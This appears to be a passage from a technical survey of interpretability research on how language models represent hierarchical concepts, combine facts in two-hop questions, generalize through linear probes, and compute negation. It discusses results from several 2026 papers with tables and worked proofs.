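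Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on Gemma 2B, using the vectors that the model compares with its final activation to score each possible next word. They took general and specific concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. The difference between a specific concept and its more general parent was nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent. High dimensionality alone doesn't explain this, even though it makes most pairs of vectors nearly perpendicular. Subtracting an unrelated "parent" of equal length would leave a difference that points partly away from that parent, with a cosine of about −0.71. When Nava and Wyart shuffled the parents, the cosines did move far from zero.

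*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports the same pattern for human languages in several models. The vectors for three Germanic languages form a triangle, and the vectors for four form a tetrahedron. Both shapes are roughly at right angles to the direction for Germanic languages as a whole.

But Nava and Wyart doubt that the pattern reveals a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Words for closely related concepts occur near each other in text more often than words for distant ones. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted a curve in which a measure of this co-occurrence falls to about 29% of its previous value with each step through the tree. Vectors built from a curve of this kind alone, without any language model, had the same nearly perpendicular differences. They also separated plants from animals first and then birds from fish, as the vectors in Gemma did. So the geometry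 can arise from word statistics, though this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether four models use such directions in their middle layers. They used a linear map to approximate how a model gets from a thing to its category, such as from Tokyo to Japan, and derived a direction for each category from that map. They then evaluated the directions on held-out parts of the hierarchy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right category for 75% of items. Replacing one category's direction with another's made the new category more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right category for 80% of items, but replacing them had this effect in only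 12% of cases.

If "Japan" contains "Asia" as a part, replacing "Japan" with "France" should change Tokyo's continent to Europe as well as its country to France. Sakata and colleagues made such replacements in Llama 3.1 8B and asked separately about the country, region and continent. The model ranked the new answer above the old one in 30% of cases for the country, 56% for the region and 63% for the continent. When the new country shared the old one's region and continent, as when China replaced Japan, the model kept the correct region and continent in 85% of cases. The three levels are therefore loosely connected.

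The opening section's definition of composition requires one rule for all concepts. A single map for all five domains that Sakata and colleagues studied, from places to research topics, identified 66% of categories and changed 36% of answers. Using a separate map for each domain and level raised these figures to the 75% and 56% reported above. An auditor who has worked out how a model gets from "forgery" to "fraud" should therefore expect only some of that to apply to another subject. Some concepts do not fit this scheme at all. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) contrasts the scheme with the finding by Engels and colleagues that certain concepts, such as the days of the week, need more than one dimension.

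### A proof that linear conjunction and negation conflict

*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (Chang, Mucsányi and Oh, 2026) proves that, under certain linear conditions, adding vectors cannot work for conjunction if reversing a vector's sign also works for negation. The vector for a statement p is the gradient of the model's score for p, not an activation. It describes how that score responds to a small change in the model's weights. Chang and colleagues use these gradients to study whether a small update that teaches the model one fact will automatically correct its beliefs about related facts.

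Write u for the vector of p. Chang and colleagues assume the following:

- **Negation reverses the sign.** The vector for "not p" is −u, so any update that raises the score of p lowers the score of "not p" by the same amount.
- **Conjunction is a function of the parts.** Some function F gives the vector for "p and q" from the vectors for p and q, and their order doesn't matter.
- **Repetition changes nothing.** "p and p" means p, so F(u, u) = u.
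- **Conjunction preserves linear relations.** If a weighted sum of statement vectors is zero, it stays zero after "and q" is attached to every statement in it. This forces F to be bilinear, which means that multiplying either input by a number multiplies the output by that number.

"Not p and not p" means "not p", so F(−u, −u) = −u. But F is bilinear, so the two minus signs cancel and F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u. Then u = −u, so u is zero. Since p could be any statement, every vector is zero, and no update can teach the model anything.

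The contradiction "p and not p" leads to the same result. Taking the minus sign out of F(u, −u) gives −F(u, u) = −u, the vector for "not p". Writing the first u as −(−u) and taking out that minus sign instead gives −F(−u, −u) = u, the vector for p, and the two vectors are equal only if u = 0.

The proof is correct, but the last assumption is hard to accept. Because p and "not p" have opposite vectors, their sum is zero. The assumption then requires the vectors for "p and q" and "not p and q" to sum to zero as well, for every q. For example, if p is "the act was intended" and q is "the act was harmful", any update that raised the score of "harmful and intended" would have to lower the score of "harmful and not intended" by the same amount. But an update that makes a model more confident that the act was harmful, without changing its confidence that the act was intended, should raise both scores.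 Averaging the two vectors satisfies the other three assumptions without any collapse and violates only this one.

A single nonlinear unit also avoids the conflict in activations. Suppose a model stores each concept as +1 when it is true and −1 when it is false, so that negation changes the sign. A common type of unit adds its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. If it adds the two concepts, it outputs 2 when both are true and 0 in the other three cases, so it detects the conjunction perfectly. Chang and colleagues limit their result to small linear updates and say it may not hold when larger changes alter the gradients.

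Current models do not even meet the first condition. Chang and colleagues compared gradients from the last part of the network for 410 pairs such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is not Paris". The average cosine was 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in the larger Qwen3-30B and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B, whereas opposite vectors would have a cosine of −1. An update that makes a model more likely to output "Paris" after "is" will therefore usually make it more likely to output "Paris" after "is not" too. Someone who corrects a model's answer about whether an act was consensual would need to check the negated statement separately.

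### Subspaces instead of single directions

Another approach represents each concept as a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, rather than as a single vector. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) gives broader concepts more dimensions and places the subspace of a specific concept inside that of a more general one. "A and B" is the intersection of the two subspaces. "Not A" is the orthogonal complement of A, the set of all vectors at right angles to A's subspace.

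These operations avoid the collapse in the proof. Let P be the projection onto A, which keeps the part of a vector inside A and discards the rest. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so "A and A" is A. The projection for "not A" is I − P, where I leaves every vector unchanged, so negation is no longer a change of sign. "A and not A" gives P(I − P) = 0 for any projection P, as a contradiction should.

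Moreira and colleagues trained small sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a fixed representation, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then combined sentences that the encoders had only seen separately. One premise described two children eating sandwiches on a picnic blanket. It supports "people are eating, and not sitting directly on the grass" and contradicts "people are eating, and sitting directly on the grass". The scores below give the chance that a supported combination ranks above a contradicted one, so guessing would score 50%:

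| Representation | How it combines sentences | "A and B" | "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vectors | Average; difference for "not" | 83–91% | 49–69% |
| Boxes | Overlap; no operation for "not" | 90–92% | – |
| Subspaces | Intersection; complement for "not" | 95–97% | 90–96% |

Averaging two vectors worked fairly well, but subtracting one from another performed close to chance. Part of the failure may come from the classifier that judged the vectors, because it was trained on vectors of ordinary sentences and the difference between two of them may not resemble its training data. The test was also small, with 600 combinations built from 150 premises, and a language model generated the sentences. The subspaces came from encoders designed to produce them, so an auditor cannot assume that an ordinary language model contains anything similar.

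Even exact subspaces do not always follow ordinary logic. Suppose "harmful" is a line in a plane and "intended" is another line at 45° to it. The two lines meet only at the origin, so "harmful and intended" is empty. "Not intended" is the line at right angles to "intended", which also meets "harmful" only at the origin. Harmful acts would then exist, but none would be either intended or unintended. The operations behave like ordinary logic only when each subspace is spanned by axes from a single perpendicular set.

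## Combinations a model has not seen before

An auditor can test only a small share of the combinations of concepts that a model will encounter in use. Twenty yes-or-no concepts (was anyone harmed, did someone intend it, did the other person consent, and so on) already give 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. The auditor has to infer how the model will handle the untested ones, so the audit depends on compositional generalization. Both the model's behaviour and the auditor's probes have to generalize, and either can fail to do so even if the other succeeds.

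### Familiar words in new commands

The best-known test of this ability is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. A small grammar generates all 20,910 commands from 13 words, so the experimenter can decide exactly which combinations to hold back from training. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, the standard architecture for language at the time:

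| Commands held back from training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that require longer action sequences | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the training data included the held-back command on its own many times and other verbs in every kind of combination. The network generalized "turn left" to new combinations because the same action also occurs in commands such as "walk left". The jumping action occurred only in the single-word command, and the network did not learn to represent "jump" like the other verbs. The cosine similarity between the representations of "run" and "look" was 0.73, while the command closest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

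Even the successes looked odd, because a network that had mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". The networks could learn to combine "jump" with other words, but only from many examples. Training on eight such combinations raised accuracy on the others to 38.3%, and training on 32 raised it to 88.4%.

Researchers soon disputed what SCAN measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that a network can do well on it without generalizing strongly. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which convolutional networks scored higher than recurrent ones, but made errors that suggested they had not fully learned any of the rules. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which a pretrained language model matched or beat architectures designed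 for SCAN. But a pretrained model's training text already contains "jump" in many sentences, so the experimenter no longer controls which combinations are new to the model.

Many researchers now test whether models can combine facts. "In what year was the author of *1984* born?" is a two-hop question, because the model needs the answer to one question (who wrote it) to look up the answer to another (when Orwell was born). In symbols, the model has to compute g(f(x)), where f maps a book to its author and g maps a person to a birth year. The experimenter usually asks for an immediate answer, so that the model has to combine the facts internally rather than write out the author's name first.

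Models can also answer some two-hop questions without combining the two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may get this right simply by associating Johansson with the United States. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

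Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models fail on a combined question after answering both of its parts correctly. On four tasks, this "compositionality gap" was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. Later models have improved a lot. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. The answers were hard to guess, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" An informal test in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* found that the model's limit was about four to five hops.

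### What linear probes need in order to generalize

An auditor who trains a probe for "misled" on some combinations also needs it to work on others. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out what a network's representations must look like for linear probes to do this perfectly. They consider k concepts, each of which has some value in every input, and train one linear classifier per concept on a permitted set of combinations. They then impose three requirements:

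- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, the space contains a region that the classifiers assign to that combination.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set correctly classify all combinations, including those outside the set.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

For yes-or-no concepts and a standard training method, Uselis and colleagues prove that these requirements force the representation z of a combination to be a sum with one vector per concept:

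z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ.

Each uᵢ takes one of two values, depending on whether concept i is present, so adding a concept moves the representation by the same amount in the same direction, whatever else is present. With ten concepts, 20 vectors account for all 1,024 combinations. The difference between a concept's two values must also be at right angles to the corresponding difference for every other concept. This geometry is sufficient, as well as necessary, for linear probes to generalize.

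The proof covers two rules for choosing the training set. The first allows any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them. Half of all combinations contain a given concept, so a set this large always gives the classifier examples both with and without it. The second allows sets of only 1 + k combinations, made up of a starting combination and k others that each differ from it in one concept. For ten concepts, the rules require 513 and 11 examples respectively. An auditor would much prefer to use 11, but this is reliable only if the geometry is right.

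If the directions for two concepts are at right angles, a probe for one of them will correctly classify texts with neither concept, either one alone or both, even if one of these four cases was missing from training. This can fail when the directions overlap, as "misled" and "on purpose" do with the cosine of 0.6 from the previous section. Suppose an auditor trains the probe for "misled" on texts with neither concept, with "misled" alone and with both. Training converges towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, which here means measuring the activation along the "misled" direction with a threshold of 0.5. A text in which someone acted on purpose but misled nobody measures 0.6, so the probe wrongly detects "misled". If the auditor had left out the texts with both concepts instead, the probe would have learned to correct for the overlap and classified all four cases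 correctly.

Uselis and colleagues also prove that k concepts need at least k dimensions for linear probes to read all of them in every combination. A model with 4,096 dimensions therefore can't make 10,000 concepts readable in every combination. Superposition can fit more concepts than dimensions only because most combinations never occur, but an auditor may be interested in the rare ones.

Uselis and colleagues tested how closely three families of image models come to representing a combination of concepts as a sum of one vector per concept. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with captions, and DINO learns from pictures alone. The test pictures varied systematically in properties such as shape, size, colour and position. After the researchers discarded everything in the representations that the probes did not use, these sums explained about 40 to 60% of the remaining variation, compared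 with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Adding concept vectors therefore leaves a large part of even the relevant variation unexplained.

The models came closer to satisfying the condition on angles. Differences belonging to separate concepts had an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. Probes were also more accurate on unseen combinations in models whose representations were closer to sums. This is a correlation across models, and better training could improve both.

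The proof applies to linear readouts of a fixed representation. It doesn't require the inputs to be images, so it should also cover linear probes on language models, but Uselis and colleagues measured only vision models. The proof also doesn't cover relations, because it represents each input as just a list of concept values.

The theorem also assumes that every combination can occur. Every bird is an animal, so the theorem doesn't require "bird" and "animal" to be at right angles. Harm and intention can each occur without the other, so the requirement applies to them. But few models would satisfy it exactly, and Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization, since a probe could be useful even if its probabilities changed slightly with the training set.

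### Predicting which combinations will fail

If overlapping directions cause errors, an auditor might be able to find the risky combinations by measuring only their parts. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this idea. They represent each part of a combination by one or more vectors, taken from the model's activations on other texts that contain that part, so they don't need to run the model on the combination itself. Their compositional interference score for a combination with n vectors a₁, …, aₙ is

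CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|.

For each vector, the formula adds up the absolute values of its cosines with all the others and divides by n. The score is the highest of these results. If three vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the vector with cosines of 0.6 and 0.2 has the highest total, 0.8, so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. For two vectors, the score is half the absolute value of their cosine.

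Lu and colleagues applied the score in three settings:

- **SCAN:** they trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on between 4 and 80% of the commands. The parts were words such as "jump" and "twice".
- **Two-hop questions:** the parts were the two simple questions, such as "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". They kept only cases in which the model answered both correctly.
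- **Facts across languages:** the parts were a fact stated in English and a set of directions typical of text in the target language. The model had to recall the fact in that language.

To evaluate the score, they ranked combinations by it, highest first, and checked whether the failures were near the top. The measure in the table below (the area under the precision–recall curve) is roughly the share of failures among the combinations flagged so far, averaged over the ranking. A random ranking gets the model's overall failure rate, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

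| Task | Model | Random ranking | Ranking by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 4% of commands in training | Transformer with 12 dimensions | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, 8% of commands in training | Transformer with 64 dimensions | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| Two-hop questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-hop questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-hop questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
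| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

The score beat a random ranking in 29 of the 30 model-language pairs, all except Qwen2.5-14B in Chinese. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, stores some facts directly in Chinese and so has nothing to combine.

The score is much less informative about any single combination. For two-hop questions in Llama-3.2-3B, its correlation with correctness was −0.21, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is right. When Lu and colleagues grouped the questions into bins and compared average accuracies, the size of the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.89, because averaging removes most of the effect of other causes of error. An auditor could use the score to choose which combinations to test first, but a low score wouldn't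 show that a particular combination is safe.

The two-hop results also depend on how the vectors are prepared. Similar prompts produce similar activations whatever the prompts say, so Lu and colleagues subtract the average activation of each group of similar prompts before measuring angles. Without this step, the ranking for Llama-3.2-3B was slightly worse than random, with higher scores going with *better* accuracy. Higher scores still predicted failure within each group, but differences between groups in typical score and difficulty hid the pattern. Lu and colleagues also chose the layer using a tenth of the examples, for which they already knew whether the model had succeeded. Someone auditing rare combinations of harm and consent might have few known failures to use.

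It is also unclear how much of the prediction comes from interference itself. For instance, rare words could have both unusual directions and high error rates. In SCAN, where the whole training set is known, Lu and colleagues compared the score with how often words occurred and how often they occurred together. Of the three measures, the score correlated most strongly with correctness in 11 of 13 models.

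Another check gave weaker support. They trained networks on identical data with different random starting points, and kept 75 of them. If the score measured each network's particular geometry, a network's own scores should predict its failures much better than the other networks' scores do. On average, a network's own scores ranked 42nd of 75, from worst to best, at predicting its failures, where chance would give 38th. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but its small size suggests that the networks share most of what the score detects, perhaps because some commands are harder for all of them. A stronger test would change the angle between two concepts inside a model and check whether the model's errors change.

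### One step or two

A model can answer a two-hop question without finding the intermediate fact. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for that fact inside Llama 3 (3B) on tasks such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish or giving the birth year of a film's director. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, to see which words the model would rank highest if it stopped there. If "authentic" ranks highly while the model is turning "bogus" into "auténtico", the model has probably found the English opposite first.

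The intermediate word appeared clearly before the answer when the model had to give an opposite in Spanish. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, even if the year was correct. Results also differed between adding 10 before doubling and adding 100 before doubling, though the two tasks have the same structure. Of the individual examples, 82% showed either a strong sign of the intermediate result or almost none.

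The logit lens can miss information that the model stores in another form, so a missing name doesn't prove that the model skipped the step. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore also used a causal intervention. They took an activation from the model while it was finding the German word for the opposite of one adjective, and inserted it while the model was finding the Spanish word for the opposite of another. The original Spanish answer fell by 0.95 on their measure. The Spanish word for the inserted opposite rose by 0.20, as expected if the model uses the intermediate word. But the German word for that opposite rose by 0.24, so the activation apparently also carried the instruction to translate into German, or the German answer itself.

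The model's route seems to depend on how it represents the inputs and answers. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector that leads from the input's vector at the start of the model to the answer's vector at the end. They found less evidence of an intermediate result in tasks where such a vector fitted better (r² = 0.65). They suggest that a model treats a combination as a single unit if training has given it a direct representation of the whole, and otherwise works through the parts.

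The pattern held in four other models, but it is a correlation. For Llama 3 (3B), it is based on 12 tasks, three of which are the same task with different target languages. The correlation was also weaker (r² = 0.30) with another method of decoding the activations.

Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether an intermediate result was present (r² = 0.22), so it is a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer. The intermediate result was often present even when the answer was wrong, so a model can complete the first step and still fail at the second.

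Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test whether models that work through the parts generalize better, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. The networks learned every fact individually, but only some of the facts appeared in two-hop questions during training. The networks learned to answer new questions if the second fact had already been the second step in other questions. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the networks had learned both facts. The failure with "jump" was much the same, since the network had learned that command but had never used it in a combination.

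Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to how the network divides work between its layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate item, and the upper layers then have to look up the second fact. They have never learned to do this for facts seen only in isolation. Training the upper layers to look up those facts from internal representations substantially improved accuracy. So did passing activations through the same layers twice, which lets the network reuse its lower layers for the second step.

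Reusing layers does not always help, though. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a network that reused layers answered almost no questions whose intermediate item had never appeared in a two-hop training example.

Larger models show related limits when researchers control what they have learned. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models recalled people's birth years almost perfectly, yet most scored close to chance on two-hop questions about them. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%. Frontier models do far better on familiar facts, but those results don't show how they would handle a fact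 they have only seen alone.

An auditor can't infer from correct answers that a model has combined the relevant concepts. A model judging whether a medical procedure was acceptable could first work out whether the patient consented and then apply a rule about consent, or it could reach a verdict directly by matching the case to familiar kinds. Both methods might give the right answer to every test question. But if the model uses the direct method, a probe for consent may find nothing that affects the verdict, and the model may fail when a patient withholds consent in an unfamiliar way. To tell the methods apart, the auditor could take the activation that seems to represent consent in a case where the patient consented, insert it into a case where the patient refused, and check whether the verdict changes.

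## How language models compute negation

Negation applies to a single concept, which makes it the simplest case of composition, but a model can't handle it by adding up the evidence from each word. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "amphibian" makes the wrong answer "frog" more likely, while "not" doesn't make any particular animal more likely because it can precede any concept. As Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Process Negation*, the model has to combine "not" with "amphibian" before either word helps it find the answer.

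Older language models handled negation badly, and larger ones did worse. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave models prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and counted wrong completions such as "painkiller". Within the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model made the fewest errors.

### Suppression and construction

Zhou and colleagues consider two ways in which a model could complete "An X that is not Y is a":

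- **Suppression:** the model promotes words for X and pushes down those with property Y. It promotes animals in general, for example, but holds back "frog" and "newt".
- **Construction:** the model builds a representation of "not Y", which then promotes words of its own. "Not an amphibian" might promote mammals.

A model could produce "dog" either by constructing a representation of the negated phrase or by suppressing the concept being negated. An auditor can look for a representation of "not deceptive" if the model constructs one, but will find only a weaker effect of "deceptive" if the model just suppresses that concept.

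To find out which method models use, Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, giving 648 negated prompts. They paired each one with an affirmative version, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". Each pair had two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog", and a model was correct if it scored the right one higher, so guessing would give 50%. They tested six models with about 7 billion parameters, all without any training beyond predicting text:

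| Model | Correct, affirmative | Correct, negated | "Not" shifts scores the right way | Correct, negated, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

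In more than 95% of cases, adding "not" moved the models' scores towards the right answer. The shift can be too small to change which answer scores higher, so the models might seem to ignore "not" if judged by the negated prompts alone. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points in the affirmative prompt and "not" shifts the balance by 4 points towards "dog", "frog" still leads by 2.

An accuracy near 50% could also mean the models were guessing. Zhou and colleagues checked this with published versions of OLMo 2 from different stages of training. The model's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered, which suggests it had learned a bias towards the affirmative answer.

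### From "not" to an answer

Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads carry information between words by giving every earlier position a weight and copying information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Neurons then transform the activation at each position separately. The model forms its prediction at the last position of the prompt, so information about "not amphibian" has to reach that position.

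Zhou and colleagues traced this route in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

1. By layer 4, attention has carried information about "not" to the word "amphibian". A linear classifier can tell from the activation at that word, almost without error, whether the prompt is negated.
2. Around layer 14, attention carries the combined information to the last position. When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention there, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply.
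3. Around layer 17, other heads favour answers that go with "amphibian", such as "frog". Blocking attention in these layers *raised* accuracy.
4. Neurons in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the result into specific words.

The experiment blocked attention by letting the last position draw only on itself and on the empty marker at the start of the prompt. The last position already gives these two positions 64 to 80% of its attention, so the change is fairly mild. Blocking attention from layer 17 onward raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% and hardly affected its accuracy on affirmative prompts. Late attention therefore overrides some of the negation that earlier layers computed.

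The gains are probably somewhat overstated, since Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they tested it on. Even with that choice, about a third of the answers were wrong, so late attention can't be the only problem.

### The evidence for construction

To see what the attention around layer 14 contributes, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens from the previous section to its output. The output promoted "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". As construction predicts, these words name alternatives to property Y rather than just lacking it.

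Zhou and colleagues then had a language model label the ten most promoted words in each of layers 10 to 18. It labelled at least one word as related to "not Y" for over 80% of the prompts. It labelled at least one of the ten most suppressed words as related to Y for just over 30%. Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14, where blocking attention did the most damage. They conclude that models use both methods but rely more on construction.

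The examples are good evidence that construction happens, but the comparison of 80% with 30% is less convincing. Far more words are related to "not in Asia" than to "in Asia", and the labelling model was told to accept any word that strongly implied "not Y". With nine layers and ten words per layer, each prompt had 90 chances of a match. Labelling the same words against an unrelated concept would show how many matches arise by chance.

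Zhou and colleagues also looked for constructed concepts among the latents of sparse autoencoders. They inspected about 50 latents for each of 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable latents across 8 prompts. After "operating systems that are not open source", for example, one latent promoted "Windows" and ".exe". For the other prompts, they could not interpret the latents, or the relevant part of the activation was in the autoencoder's error.

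The alternative a model substitutes for a negation can also be too narrow. A model that replaces "not a gas" with "solid" leaves out liquids, which are not gases either. A model that treated "not deceptive" as "honest" would misjudge an assistant that said nothing.

### Repeating the original answer

In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues, in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested newer models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city is a good answer. They built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks, negating each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one:

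| Model | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |

Larger Gemma models handle negation better than smaller ones, the reverse of what Truong and colleagues found for GPT-Neo. When the models changed their answer, 87 to 98% of the new answers were of the same kind as the original, such as another city.

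But these questions are odd enough that a person asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might suspect a typo and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues had annotators check that a sample of the questions was grammatical and clear, but they did not measure how people answer them. The failure rates may therefore overstate how often models misread an ordinary sentence such as "The patient did not consent."

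When a question was negated, models were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been more confident in it. We would expect the opposite if they used their knowledge of the answer to decide what to exclude. Models also had favourite answers to negated questions. For example, a model that favours "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital will be right for Spain and wrong for France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues compared, models repeated their original answer more often when it was also their favourite.

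### The negation direction

Yoon and colleagues traced the successful cases in Gemma 3 12B. Information about "not" first reaches the words that set the category, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. In layers 22 to 25, it moves from those words and others to the last position. The direct route from "not" to the last position contributes very little.

Subtracting the last-position activation for each original question from the activation for its negated version produced similar differences across questions. At layer 22, their average cosine with the mean difference was 0.853. A single negation direction therefore accounts for about 73% of the squared length of a typical difference (0.853 squared), and the rest varies with the question.

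Subtracting the mean difference from the activation for negated questions tests whether the model uses this direction. With this change, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Although the intervention changed only one position, the outputs of later attention heads and neurons also moved towards their values for the original question. Later layers therefore respond to the direction, so it does more than mark the presence of "not".

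The effect was much smaller in some other models. Subtracting the mean difference at layer 24 raised the rate of original answers from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B, but only from 19.6% to 19.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Layer 24 was a poor choice for Llama, however. When Yoon and colleagues intervened at layer 14 instead and continued while the model wrote its answer, the balance between the two answers moved 21% of the way back to its value without "not".

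### What the direction changes

Three kinds of component respond to the negation direction in Gemma 3 12B:

- **Heads that retrieve the original answer** pay less attention to words such as "Spain". One head in layer 31 gave such words 36% of its attention without negation and 9% with it.
- **Heads that promote the category** pay more attention to words such as "the capital of". Removing their output made answers throughout the category less likely, not just the alternative that the model had chosen.
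- **Neurons that favour particular alternatives** promote answers such as "Paris". They tend to promote the same few answers whatever the original answer was.

Yoon and colleagues reset some of these components to the values they have when "not" is absent, then measured how far the balance between the two answers moved back. Resetting five heads moved it 21% of the way, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. Resetting 256 neurons moved it 25%, compared with almost nothing for random neurons. Resetting both moved it 35%, so much of the effect must come from other components.

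The neurons suppress answers as well as promote them. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' response to negation, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the alternative fell by 1.1. The alternative gained relative to the original answer only because it fell less.

The model's representation of the answer changed accordingly. Yoon and colleagues used the subspaces of the activation that control the answer's category and the choice within that category. They found that negation left the category largely intact but pushed the choice in much the same direction for every question, towards the favourite answer.

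### Why confident answers survive

Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures to a correction that is too weak. Suppose negation shifts the balance by 4 points towards an alternative. The model then switches to the alternative if the original answer led by 3 points, but still gives the original answer if it led by 6. A model that used the original answer to decide what to exclude would not have this problem, because greater certainty about Madrid would make it easier to rule Madrid out.

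Two findings support this explanation. First, when the model repeated its answer, the components still responded to negation, but less strongly. The head in layer 31, for example, reduced its attention to words such as "Spain" from 38% to 17%, rather than to 9%. Second, doubling the neurons' response changed the answer in 41% of the failed cases, while removing what five of the retrieval heads drew from these words changed it in only 5%.

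But one of the tests by Yoon and colleagues did not fit this explanation. If the model repeats confident answers because it retrieves them more strongly, the retrieval heads should support the original answer more in failed cases than in successful ones. They found no such difference in three models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker in failed cases. The extra confidence may come from other components. The strength of the link between confidence and repetition also varied from model to model.

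### Training models to correct more strongly

If the correction is too weak, training might strengthen it. For each pair of questions, Yoon and colleagues' method takes the change that "not" makes to the model's scores and multiplies it until another answer outscores the original by a required margin. This margin increases with the model's confidence in the original answer. The model is then trained to reproduce the adjusted scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to questions without negation.

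Training Gemma 3 12B on one of the six benchmarks raised the share of answers that changed under negation from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from that benchmark, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five. At least 97% of the new answers stayed in the right category, and the average score on four tests of general ability fell only from 78.0 to 77.7.

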